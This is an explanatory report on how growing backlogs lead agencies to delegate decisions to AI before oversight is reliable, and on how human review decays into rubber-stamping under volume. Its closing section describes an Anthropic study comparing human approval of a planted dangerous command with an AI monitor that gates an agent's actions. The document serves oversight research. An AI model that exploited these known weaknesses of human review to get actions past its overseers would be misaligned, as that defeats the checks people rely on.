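# How backlogs push institutions to hand decisions to AI before oversight is ready

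## Backlogs, delegation and what "too early" means

In many public agencies, courts, hospitals and software companies, cases arrive faster than staff can finish them. Many of these institutions now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort, summarise, draft or decide part of the work, usually under a rule that a person must approve the result. A long queue may push an institution to hand over decisions before it has any good way of knowing when the AI is wrong. The same queue may then lead staff to approve results with little or no checking.

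A referee who hears appeals from people denied unemployment benefits might finish a hearing with a few hundred other appeals waiting. A language model has already turned the transcript and evidence into a complete ruling, ready for the referee to sign. Nevada's employment agency has bought roughly this tool from Google. According to officials' timings in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool takes five minutes to write a ruling, a person working without it takes between ten minutes and several hours, and checking the tool's work adds ten to thirty minutes. Even with a careful check, the tool saves hours on a long case, but on a short one it saves no time unless the referee checks less.

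### Queues and signatures

The arrival rate is how many cases come in per week, and capacity is how many the institution can finish per week. A backlog is the set of cases still waiting because arrivals have exceeded capacity. An office that receives 500 claims a week and can finish 450 adds 50 to its backlog every week, or 2,600 a year, even if everyone there works hard.

A backlog can grow because more cases arrive or because there are fewer people to decide them. When the pandemic closed Nevada's hotels and casinos in 2020, unemployment claims rose from a normal 20,000 a week to 200,000, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), reports that the US Social Security Administration (SSA)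 lost 13% of the judges who hear disability appeals between January 2025 and January 2026. By February 2026, nearly 344,000 cases were waiting for a hearing, over 73,000 more than in January 2025. CBPP, a think tank that criticizes the staffing cuts, says only that they "appear to be contributing" to the growth. Unlike a pandemic, though, a shortage of judges can result from staffing decisions.

Human sign-off is a person's formal approval of an AI output, however little time it takes. Review time is how long the person spends checking that output. A rule can require sign-off without specifying a review time.

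Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. People overlook problems because the system did not flag them, and they act on mistaken advice. The strength of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. One clean way to measure it is to ask people for their own judgement, then show them the machine's, and count how often a right answer changes to a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in computer-assisted pathology, describes this method and notes that earlier findings on time pressure conflict.

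A longer queue can make referees sign rulings faster without increasing automation bias. One referee may sign after thirty seconds out of misplaced trust in the software. Another may doubt the ruling but sign just as fast because four hundred people are waiting. The second referee has no automation bias, so training to reduce it would not change what happens.

### The steps of delegation

Delegation means giving an AI system part or all of a decision, and it comes in degrees. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave designers a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They argued that the choice needs care because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Most delegation in case work can be described in six steps.

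| Step | What the system does | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Sort | Puts cases into an order or into piles | An email filter moves suspected spam out of the inbox |
| Summarise | Condenses a file for the person who will decide | A phone shows two lines in place of a long group chat |
| Draft | Writes a text for a person to edit and send | An email program proposes a reply |
| Recommend | Proposes an outcome for a person to weigh | A map app suggests a route and the driver picks one |
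| Decide with sign-off | Settles the outcome unless a person objects | An expenses system marks a receipt for approval and a manager clicks |
| Decide alone | Settles the outcome and acts on it | A bank's software blocks a card payment at midnight |

The lower steps affect outcomes more than they seem to. If a spam filter misfiles a job offer, the offer may lapse before anyone sees it. A summary that omits the doctor's letter can cause a disability claim to fail, and a draft ruling already contains a conclusion. The step used in practice may also differ from the one in the policy document. Software that only recommends in the morning, when the referee reads the file first, may be deciding by late afternoon, with the referee just signing off.

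Some writers use "delegation" only for the bad cases. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) defines AI delegation as adopting a system's output into a consequential decision with little independent checking, little comparison with alternatives or reduced deliberation. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that supervision at high volume can become a rubber stamp. They concede that the evidence for delegation in this sense is uneven, since most studies they cite record willingness or self-reported use rather than what people did when a decision was at stake. The wider meaning has an advantage here because it leaves open whether people who work from an AI draft keep checking it properly, which needs to be investigated.

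*The Delegation Divide* (2026) is an index of how far AI agents could take over particular work tasks, on a scale from no meaningful role to full delegation. Its raters judge only technical feasibility, not what employers do or what the law allows. A task can therefore get the highest rating even if a given office is in no position to hand it over.

### A test for "too early"

It is tempting to judge a launch by how it turned out. But an office that switches on an untested system and gets lucky has still moved too early, and an office that tests, monitors and then meets a rare failure may not have. A fair test uses only what the institution knew and could do on the day it started:

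1. Does it know how often the system is wrong on its own real cases?
2. Can it catch the errors that occur in use?
3. Can it undo them soon enough to matter to the person affected?
4. Does someone have the time and the authority to stop the system?

Delegation that begins while the answer to any of these is no is premature.

A vendor's demonstration or a high score on a general benchmark isn't enough to establish the error rate. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams that mix people and AI, treats a system as unproven at any type of task it has never done, whatever its general abilities, and allows it more autonomy only based on evidence gathered at lower levels. An office can gather the first evidence while nobody's benefits depend on the result, by running the system on finished cases or alongside staff and comparing the answers.

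The office then needs an acceptance threshold, the measured accuracy a system must reach before it goes into use. In Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, Amy Perez, who oversaw unemployment modernisation in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, says a tool should be at least as good as a human. That is a sensible threshold, but an office can apply it only if it has measured its own staff's errors.

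Institutions most easily fool themselves about catching errors, because a human sign-off looks like proof that someone is catching them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents and found that they relied on a kind of oversight that, according to the vast majority of research, people cannot perform reliably. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, publish that evidence and win public approval before adopting the algorithm. The studies behind this conclusion predate today's language models, so their error figures may not carry over, but the burden of proof still applies because a signature doesn't show that the reviewer would catch an error. One direct way to test this is an audit sample, in which staff fully recheck a random selection of finished cases.

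Whether an institution can undo an error depends more on the kind of case than on the software. A clerk can restore a misfiled email in seconds, but an agency that pays a wrongly withheld benefit a year late cannot reverse an eviction that happened in the meantime. The law may also prevent a correction. Elizabeth Carmona, an attorney with Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court there cannot replace a referee's judgement on questions of fact with its own, so a fact that the software invented and the referee signed could survive an appeal. *HAIF* limits autonomy according to the consequences of error, even for a system with a mature record on well-defined, easily checked work. Such a system gets the framework's tier 4 by default if its mistakes are internal and correctable, but tier 2 if they involve legal, financial or safety matters.

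Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno ask whether the human in the loop has the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest an output. Halting the whole tool also requires another way to handle the cases. If an office has let its staff shrink because it relies on the tool, switching the tool off immediately brings back the backlog, which gives the official with the authority to do so a strong reason to hesitate.

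This test is demanding, and how strictly it applies should depend on the stakes. Software that sorts post for a clerk to read the same day needs far less proof than software that ends someone's income. Failing the test doesn't settle what the institution should do, because the people waiting in the queue are also at risk.

### What waiting costs

By the SSA's own figures, applicants for disability benefits waited an average of 227 days for a first decision as of October 2024, and another 234 if they asked the agency to reconsider. Martin O'Malley, then the agency's commissioner, said in *Testimony by Martin O'Malley* (November 2024) that about 30,000 people died in 2023 with an application pending. The wait did not necessarily cause those deaths, since many applicants are gravely ill, and O'Malley noted that those who died were a small share of all those waiting. But faster decisions would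 have reached some of them in time. Backlogs this large can also shrink. The SSA told the Washington Examiner, for *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026), that pending disability claims had dropped from 1.27 million to 830,000 in twenty months.

A hypothetical example shows the trade-off between delay and error. Suppose 10,000 people are waiting for a benefit to which they are all entitled, and an AI system would answer each of them four months sooner. Together they would gain 40,000 months of earlier payments. Now suppose the system wrongly refuses 200 people whom staff would have approved, and half of them never appeal. If each of those 100 people loses ten years of benefits, the loss is 12,000 months, so by this crude count the system is worth using. If it wrongly refuses 2,000 people, the loss is 120,000 months, and the system does far more harm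 than good.

The two versions differ only in their error rate. The test starts with that number because without it an institution cannot tell whether acting quickly would help people or harm them. Large numbers of refusals are a realistic worry. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025) describes how Indiana replaced caseworkers' eligibility interviews with online forms and an inexperienced call centre, after which denials rose by 50%. That was an older kind of automation, and some of the extra denials were presumably correct, but the remaining state employees had to fix the wrong ones.

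### Is it really the backlog?

The causal claim has two parts, and either could be true without the other. First, a growing backlog leads an institution to delegate sooner, or further up the steps, than it otherwise would. Second, once the tool is running, the backlog cuts into review time until the people signing off catch few errors.

Institutions cite backlogs as a reason for using AI. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of AI systems, found that agencies repeatedly listed aims such as "managing backlogs" and "reducing workload". These stated aims may not be their main ones, since a manager who mostly wanted to cut costs would have an incentive to list the same aims. The register also includes only 42 organisations, out of more than 200 departments and agencies.

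Saving money is the rival explanation hardest to separate from the backlog, because a budget cut can create the queue that later justifies the software. Shorey describes officials who turn to technology because posts stay vacant and revenue is shrinking; the head of human resources for the state of Idaho was looking for ways to provide services with fewer people. If money is the motive, agencies without a queue should adopt AI too, and staff numbers should fall once the tool works. An agency motivated by its backlog should instead keep its staff and assign them to the waiting cases. Where a cut preceded the queue, both explanations are partly right, and the useful question is whether the agency would have delegated anyway had it kept its staff.

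Political pressure over fraud leads agencies to adopt different systems than backlogs do. *Governance and Communication of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2021) cites an earlier survey, answered by 67 Dutch government organisations, in which most of the early pilot projects aimed to find high-risk cases such as fraud. Such systems create work, because someone has to investigate each person they flag. An agency with a large backlog would have little reason to adopt one unless politicians or the public were demanding a crackdown.

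Vendors sell AI as the cure for backlogs. Google Public Sector and the technology firm Nerdery sponsored a promotional page in Government Executive, *How Nerdery and Google Public Sector help state agencies clear mission-critical backlogs*, about cutting processing times from weeks to minutes. The page shows how vendors pitch AI, but not whether the pitch persuaded anyone to buy it. It is more useful to know whether the agency went looking for a tool or a salesperson approached it first. Even that can leave the cause unclear. In Nevada, officials cite the backlog as the reason, but the talks with Google began during a sales call.

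The last rival explanation is that the AI may be better than an exhausted person with four hundred files, in which case brief review is a reasonable response to a reliable tool. Green, a critic of careless adoption, cites evidence that some algorithms predict more accurately and consistently than public servants, while others have notably high error rates. If this explanation is right, an audit sample should show that the share of cases still wrong after review falls when the tool is introduced and stays down as reviewers speed up. An institution acting for this reason should also have measured the tool's accuracy before launching it.

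Backlog trends alone are not enough to decide among these. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026), which collects cases where the public's use of AI changed demand on an agency, warns that policy and economic changes distort both backlog sizes and waiting times. It therefore accepts a case only if there is a plausible mechanism and a government source or a reputable outside source attributes the change to AI. The same caution applies to why agencies themselves adopt AI.

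It would be even better to have weekly logs of backlog size and review time from several offices that use the same tool under the same budget rules. If review time shrinks where the backlog grows and holds steady where it doesn't, the backlog is probably the cause. If review time shrinks at the same pace everywhere, growing familiarity with the software is more likely the cause. Agencies would have to be willing to keep and share these records, but CBPP reports that the SSA stopped publishing its detailed monthly figures on disability hearings in September 2025.

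## How a growing queue makes careful review cost more

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why a small rise in arrivals can put a well-run office far behind. Its simplest model has one desk that handles cases one at a time. Cases arrive at random, and the time each one takes also varies at random. The average time between a case's arrival and its completion is then:

average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrival rate)

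An office that can finish 100 cases a week and receives 90 takes a tenth of a week, on average, to complete a case after it arrives. If arrivals rise to 99, the average becomes a full week, so 10% more work makes cases take ten times as long. This happens because staff can't use idle time on Tuesday to work on cases that arrive on Friday, and an office with almost no spare capacity takes a long time to clear each backlog. At 105 arrivals, the average time keeps rising because the backlog grows by 5 cases every week.

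The time needed to clear a backlog is its size divided by the office's spare capacity, which is the number of cases it can finish each week beyond those that arrive. Suppose an office has 12,000 cases waiting, receives 900 a week and can finish 1,000. Its spare capacity is 100 cases a week, so clearing the backlog takes 120 weeks. If staff spent 10% less time on each case, they could finish 1,111 a week, which would raise the spare capacity to 211 and clear the backlog in 57 weeks. Small cuts in the time spent on each case therefore look very attractive to whoever runs the office.

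### Where the saved minutes come from

When software writes the first draft, the saving on each case is:

time saved = human time − (machine time + review time)

Suppose a person needs 60 minutes to write a ruling. If software drafts it in 5 minutes and a referee checks it in 20, the office saves 35 minutes. A faster model could save at most another 5 minutes, and often less, since the referee can work on something else while the software runs. To save any more time, a manager would have to cut the 20 minutes of review.

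This equation leaves out the time spent fixing errors that escape review. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a mathematical study of AI-assisted work, includes that time, so AI helps only if review plus expected rework takes less time than doing the job by hand. In the paper's main example, a job takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of review, but in 15% of cases an error escapes and takes more than two further hours to fix. The average is 51 minutes, an apparent saving of nine.

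Using AI doesn't always shorten waits, because the occasional long repair holds up everyone behind it. If the manual work would fill half of the staff's time, the formula in *Queue & AI* gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 with AI. If it would fill 95%, AI cuts the wait from more than ten hours to four. The waits are equal at about 76%. In these illustrative figures, the offices with the worst queues gain the most, which supports delegating under pressure. Even the office with 105 arrivals and a capacity of 100 could stop its backlog growing by sending about a third of its cases through this AI route.

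That calculation holds only if the office itself corrects the AI's errors. If a claimant or a court has to deal with them, the office's records will make the AI look cheaper than it is.

An office can also save review time by checking fewer cases. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a paper on how AI changes the demand for human checking, gives an example in which a fifth of the checking is automatic and staff have time for half of the rest, so 60% of outputs get checked. In the same example, if the volume doubles but the staff does not, the share falls to 40%.

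The alternative is to limit how many cases enter review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI output, includes such a cap and a proof that it can keep the backlog bounded. The proof also implies that if demand keeps growing by a steady percentage and review capacity does not, the share of cases admitted must shrink towards zero. An agency that has to decide every claim can't limit cases this way, so it must add staff, let the queue grow or spend less time on each case.

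### A toy model of review time

How long should a reviewer spend on one AI output? The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. The output is wrong with probability p, and an error that nobody catches costs L dollars. Reviewers find the obvious errors first, so r minutes of review miss a share e^(−kr) of them, where k measures how quickly the reviewer catches errors. With k = 0.1, ten minutes of review miss 37% of errors and twenty minutes miss 14%. Each minute of review is worth w dollars. The expected cost of a case is then:

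cost = pLe^(−kr) + wr

The first term is the expected loss from missed errors, which falls as review gets longer. The second is the cost of the reviewer's time, which rises. Another minute of review prevents expected losses of about kpLe^(−kr), so the reviewer should stop when that amount has fallen to w. Solving for r gives:

r = (1/k) ln(kpL/w)

Once w reaches kpL, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the best review time is zero.

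Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong, an uncaught error costs $1,000 and k is 0.1. If a reviewer's minute is worth $1, the best review time is 23 minutes per output, which leaves 1% of outputs wrong. At $5 a minute, the best time falls to 7 minutes and 5% are still wrong. At $10 a minute, the best review time is zero, so the full 10% stay wrong.

A reviewer's minute is worth what the institution would gain by spending it on the next waiting case, and that value can rise tenfold while the reviewer's wage stays the same. An extra minute on one file delays everyone behind it by a minute, which adds ten minutes of waiting in total when ten people are in line and nearly seven hours when 400 are. If an office with a single reviewer values each person's waiting at one cent a minute, the reviewer's minute is worth $1 when 100 people are waiting and $10 when 1,000 are. Once that exceeds the value of a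 minute spent reading a file, even a conscientious reviewer would sign files unread.

In this model, a more accurate AI shortens review without lowering the final error rate, as long as some review still takes place. That rate works out to w/(kL), which doesn't depend on the AI's own error rate, p. Suppose a new version makes half as many mistakes. At $1 a minute, the best review time falls from 23 minutes to 16, and 1% of cases are still wrong. People with cases before the office see fewer errors only once the AI alone is more accurate than the AI plus review used to be.

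Bartolucci and Vivo arrive at the same formula, with two refinements. Their reviewer glances at each draft, guesses how risky it is, and skips those below a threshold. The value of a minute of review time also depends on the queue, since longer reviews lengthen the queue and a longer queue makes each minute more valuable. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common in one worked example, the threshold rose from an 11% chance of error to 33%, so a draft with a 30% chance of being wrong would go through without review.

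In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), the worker first chooses whether to hand over the task at all. The best choice is usually all or nothing. A tiny difference in how well two workers spot errors can lead one to do the job by hand and the other to delegate it and check the result. One worker may also do the job by hand while another delegates everything without checking, only because the manual work takes them slightly different amounts of effort, even if neither is biased towards machines. If real offices behave like this, unchecked delegation could appear suddenly, and a manager watching for a slow decline might get no warning.

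The toy model assumes that enough time would reveal any error, whereas Bartolucci and Vivo allow for some that no review finds. It treats all errors as equally harmful, though wrongly ending someone's income is far worse than overpaying them by a few dollars. It also assumes that the reviewer is as alert on the hundredth file as on the first, which this report later checks against measured catch rates, and that nobody games the system by learning which cases go unread. Most importantly, it assumes that the institution knows p, k and L, though many offices have measured none of them. The model is useful for showing the direction of a backlog's effect, but its minutes and percentages are not forecasts.

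### Whose losses count

So far the institution has counted the full $1,000 cost of a wrong decision. Suppose it counts only $400, because the rest falls on a claimant who misses a rent payment or on the court that hears the appeal. At $1 a minute, it now stops reviewing each case after 14 minutes and leaves 2.5% of cases wrong.

| Value of a reviewer's minute | Review time, all $1,000 counted | Remaining errors | Review time, $400 counted | Remaining errors |
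|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 23 min | 1% | 14 min | 2.5% |
| $3 | 12 min | 3% | 3 min | 7.5% |
| $5 | 7 min | 5% | none | 10% |
| $10 | none | 10% | none | 10% |

In the first row, the shorter review saves the institution about $9 of staff time per case. The extra errors cost $15 per case, of which the institution bears $6 and everyone else bears $9. The institution therefore saves about $3 per case overall. Over 10,000 cases, 150 more people get a wrong decision.

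In economic terms, this gap between private and social loss is what makes a handover premature. When a reviewer's minute is worth between $4 and $10, the institution serves its own interests best by not checking, even though checking would still do more good than harm overall. This can happen without anyone being careless or misreading the numbers. The institution also has little reason to pay to measure its error rate, because most of the losses it would find fall on others. Above $10, approving without reading is the best choice even when every loss is counted, so a very short review isn't proof of a mistake.

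An agency may also ignore much of the harm from waiting, since that too falls on applicants. Review time in the model depends only on the ratio of L to w, so an agency that counted 40% of both would still review for the right length of time. Premature delegation becomes likely when managers give more weight to delay than to error. This is probably common, because officials can see the size of the backlog every month, while a wrong refusal may come to light only if someone appeals. An agency that fears a scandal more than a queue would make the opposite mistake and review for too long.

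Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the same argument about whole economies in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. As AI output becomes cheap and human checking stays expensive, they expect firms to find it "privately rational" to deploy unverified systems. Firms would keep the gains and leave others with the risk, so Catalini, Hui and Wu want liability rules that make firms bear the losses.

Whether doctors review carefully also depends on who within the firm pays for mistakes. Xiao's *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) models doctors who can either confirm an AI diagnosis in 5 minutes and be right 90% of the time, or diagnose independently in 10 minutes and be right 95% of the time. With the model's baseline numbers, doctors choose the careful method only if they bear more than 60% of the cost of a mistake. The platform that employs them does best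 by setting their share at 40%, which keeps them on the quick method. It can then serve 50 patients an hour with five doctors, while independent diagnosis would need at least nine. More congestion makes the platform favor AI more strongly, and the gap between its choice and the best one for society widens as mistakes become more serious. Xiao picked the numbers so that either method could be the better choice, so they illustrate a mechanism and are not evidence about real clinics.

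### Patent examiners with half the time

Even before AI drafting, there was evidence that reviewers decide differently when they have less time. At the US Patent Office, an examiner who can't state a legal reason to refuse an application has to grant it, so running out of time favours the applicant. The office allots a set number of hours per application and cuts them by 10 to 15% at each promotion. An examiner of AI patents gets 45.1 hours at pay grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14.

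Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used those promotions to see what happens when the same examiner has less time. They followed about 9,000 examiners through nearly 1.2 million applications and compared each examiner with their own earlier record, which removes the difference between lenient and strict examiners. Supervisors also assign applications more or less at random within a technology group.

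Examiners' grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7, or about 10 points higher after adjusting for years of experience. The overall grant rate was 68%. Frakes and Wasserman found that the rate jumped at each promotion and eventually drifted back down as examiners stayed in the grade, which is hard to explain if people simply grow more lenient with age. Rejections for obviousness, which require an examiner to piece together several earlier documents, fell the most. The extra patents also seem to have been weaker. Among inventions whose owners also applied in Europe and Japan, patents granted at GS-14 were 7 points less likely to win approval in both places.

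Lack of time explains the higher grant rates better than shirking does. Promotion to the top grades also brings less supervision, which could have led examiners to shirk. But grant rates rose after the earlier promotions too, where formal supervision doesn't change, and it isn't clear why shirkers would cut back most on the slowest kind of rejection. The bigger limitation here is that examiners' hours come from a schedule that has barely changed since 1976, so the study shows how having less time affects decisions but leaves open whether a backlog reduces that time.

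*Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019), by Frakes and Wasserman, concludes that the hurried review is a mistake. Doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million in patent prosecution and litigation, according to a review of the article on the legal scholarship site Jotwell. Frakes and Wasserman used their own estimates to redo the calculation of the legal scholar Mark Lemley, who had argued that hurried review is sensible because few patents matter commercially and courts can examine those few.

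Wasserman testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that examination fees cover less than half of what examination costs, and that the patent office relies heavily on fees it collects only when it grants a patent. If a bad patent leads to litigation, the people fighting over it pay for that litigation. Giving examiners more time might not by itself make their work more thorough. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) cites their cut-and-paste rejections as a reason for doubt.

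### A backlog that moved to other courts

Officials in the US immigration system said they cut review because of a backlog, a link the patent study doesn't establish. In February 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to clear a backlog of some 56,000 people waiting on the Board of Immigration Appeals, the Justice Department body that reviews deportation orders. The next month the Board extended a "streamlined" procedure to all asylum and deportation appeals. One member, instead of three, would normally decide each case and could uphold a deportation order without giving reasons. The Board's output doubled almost immediately. More of its decisions upheld deportation, and over half were unexplained orders.

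Caseload is again an argument for changing the Board. Former Appellate Immigration Judges (2026) note in a public comment that a February 2026 interim rule justifies reconsidering the Board's role as an appeals body by criticising its past management and caseload. The Center for Gender & Refugee Studies calls the rule unlawful in its *Comment on BIA Appellate Procedures IFR* (2026).

Much of the 2002 backlog moved to the federal appeals courts, because many more people challenged the Board's decisions there. The Second Circuit in New York and the Ninth Circuit in the West took most of the new cases, and their caseloads rose by more than 40%, while the other circuits were barely affected. The legal scholar Bert Huang used this as a natural experiment in *Lightened Scrutiny* (2011). Instead of the immigration cases, he studied ordinary civil appeals in the same courts, such as contract and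 copyright disputes. These came from trial courts that the surge had bypassed, so their most likely connection to the immigration cases was that the same judges and staff had to handle both.

Before the surge, the Second Circuit reversed about 10% of civil rulings and the Ninth Circuit about 13%. Three years into it, the two courts' reversal rates were about 4 percentage points lower than they otherwise would have been, while rates in the other circuits stayed flat. The surge of unrelated cases had reduced a person's chance of winning a civil appeal in those two courts by roughly a third.

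An earlier staffing crisis on the Second Circuit allowed a second test. Between 1996 and 1998, vacancies grew to five of the court's thirteen seats. Reversals fell, then recovered sharply once the Senate filled four of the vacancies. Politics can't easily explain this, since the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents rose both when judges left and when new ones were appointed.

The court records name no judges, so Huang couldn't tell whether judges read less closely, leaned more on their staff or put off the harder cases. A lower reversal rate also doesn't necessarily mean a higher error rate, because a rushed appeals court may be right to trust a trial judge who had more time with the evidence. Still, case outcomes changed with the court's caseload, as the toy model predicts.

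In both institutions, decisions shifted towards whichever option took the least work. An examiner can grant a patent without giving reasons, but a refusal needs an argument. Huang quotes an appeals judge who warned that courts may uphold some rulings because a reversal requires a long, researched opinion. For a referee with a finished AI draft, the least work is to sign it, whatever its conclusion.

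## What happens to reviewers' attention as volume rises

Unlike the toy model's reviewer, real reviewers are probably less alert on the hundredth file of the day than on the first, for three reasons. A person with less time per case checks less of it and may rely more on the machine's answer. A person who has just approved two hundred harmless outputs may approve the next one out of habit, even with enough time to check it. People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

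The only direct effect of a backlog is that reviewers have less time for each case. Habit grows with the number of approvals, so it can build up in a busy office with no backlog. The prevalence effect depends on accuracy, because the fewer errors the machine makes, the larger the share a reviewer may miss. Hiring more reviewers would ease the time pressure but might do little to weaken habit or help reviewers catch rare errors.

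### Less time per case

*Stuck on Suggestions* describes an experiment on time pressure. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. Half of the patches in each round had a time limit. The experts dropped a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7%. The time limit didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. The experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight when short of time.

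In the same experiment, AI help improved accuracy overall, and the time limit hurt experts less when they had that help than when they worked alone. Relying on the AI under time pressure was therefore a fairly good strategy on average, but it led to bigger mistakes when the AI was wrong.

Reviewers are influenced by how much work it takes to disagree with an AI, as well as by how much time they have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work. A referee with a finished AI draft is in much the same position, because changing the draft takes more work than accepting it.

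*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine gave online workers, who earn more by working fast, tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a defendant would reoffend. The other four all gave experts tasks that fitted their jobs. Experts with a reason to care seem to resist the bias better, which is encouraging for courts and hospitals. But a backlog could weaken that resistance by pushing experts, like the online workers, to finish as many cases as possible.

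More time also helps only if the reviewer makes the right check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. In the toy model, each extra minute catches some of the remaining errors, which overstates how much reviewers like these gain from extra time.

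The curve does fit the results for an AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* (2026). The reviewer looked for planted errors in drafts about company accounts. It caught none without looking anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine, so the first lookup raised the catch rate about four times as much as each later one. The reviewer also checked more when the experimenter told it that errors were more common, though people may not adjust as sensibly.

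### Rare errors

In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that people looking for an object in a cluttered picture miss it more often when it is rarely there. In such experiments, people view a series of pictures and say whether each contains the target, while the experimenter varies how many of them do. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rare has raised miss rates from 10% to 30 or 40%, with nothing else changed.

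Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancers are rare. For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into the ordinary workload of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the scans in that workload showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the added scans. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the fifteen cancers missed in the clinic, so those tumours were visible to a reader who expected to find some.

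The number of cancers differed between the clinic and the laboratory, but the radiologists in the laboratory also knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful there, but the opposite happened. A cleaner experiment would be hard to run, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their real patients had cancer.

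The effect can be much larger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets became rare, people could still tell them from other objects about as well, but wanted more evidence before answering "present". That is reasonable after a thousand clean pictures, because the next odd shape is probably nothing. Attention also plays a part. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 60 people in which most misses of rare targets came when the searcher's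 mind had drifted.

Haste doesn't fully explain why people miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes attempts to force slower responses and to have two people search together, neither of which helped. Adding more reviewers and going with the majority can also fail, because a majority vote misses any target that most reviewers miss. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the images contained one, and combining more people's answers did not lower the miss rate.

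These miss rates may not apply directly to office work. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. Office reviewers seldom find out, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead start to see a rare category where it isn't. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no prevalence effect even among novices, perhaps because its task was easy. Nearly all of this research concerns pictures, whereas a referee checking a ruling has to compare sentences with evidence.

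Still, the mechanism is plausible for AI output. *Flow-by-Flow* uses it to argue that a highly accurate system may become harder to check as it improves. Decisions can nevertheless get better, because there are fewer errors to catch. Suppose a machine's error rate fell from 50% to 1% while its checker's miss rate rose from 12% to 30%, as the radiologists' did. The share of cases still wrong after review would drop from 6% to 0.3%.

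The overall result gets worse only if the checker's miss rate rises by a larger factor than the machine's error rate falls. If the machine's error rate halved from 10% to 5% and the checker's miss rate rose from 10% to 40%, the rate of errors left after checking would double from 1% to 2%. A rise that steep seems unlikely over such a small change in the error rate. It is more conceivable when errors are already very rare, since players in the search game missed about nine times as large a share of rare items as of items that were at least six times more common.

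Paying for accuracy doesn't solve the problem. If an AI is right 99% of the time, a checker who reads nothing and approves everything is also right 99% of the time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that when pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of getting any effort from the checker grows without limit as the AI's accuracy approaches 100%.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

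The largest experiment on repeated approval comes from Anthropic, which had built a replacement for it. The company's Claude Code is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Under manual review, it pauses for the user to approve commands and file changes. The replacement, auto mode, sends these actions to a second AI model, which allows or blocks them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 professional testers the company hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

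Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also published how often the person and the automated check disagreed, and subtraction gives the other two numbers:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Running both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone.

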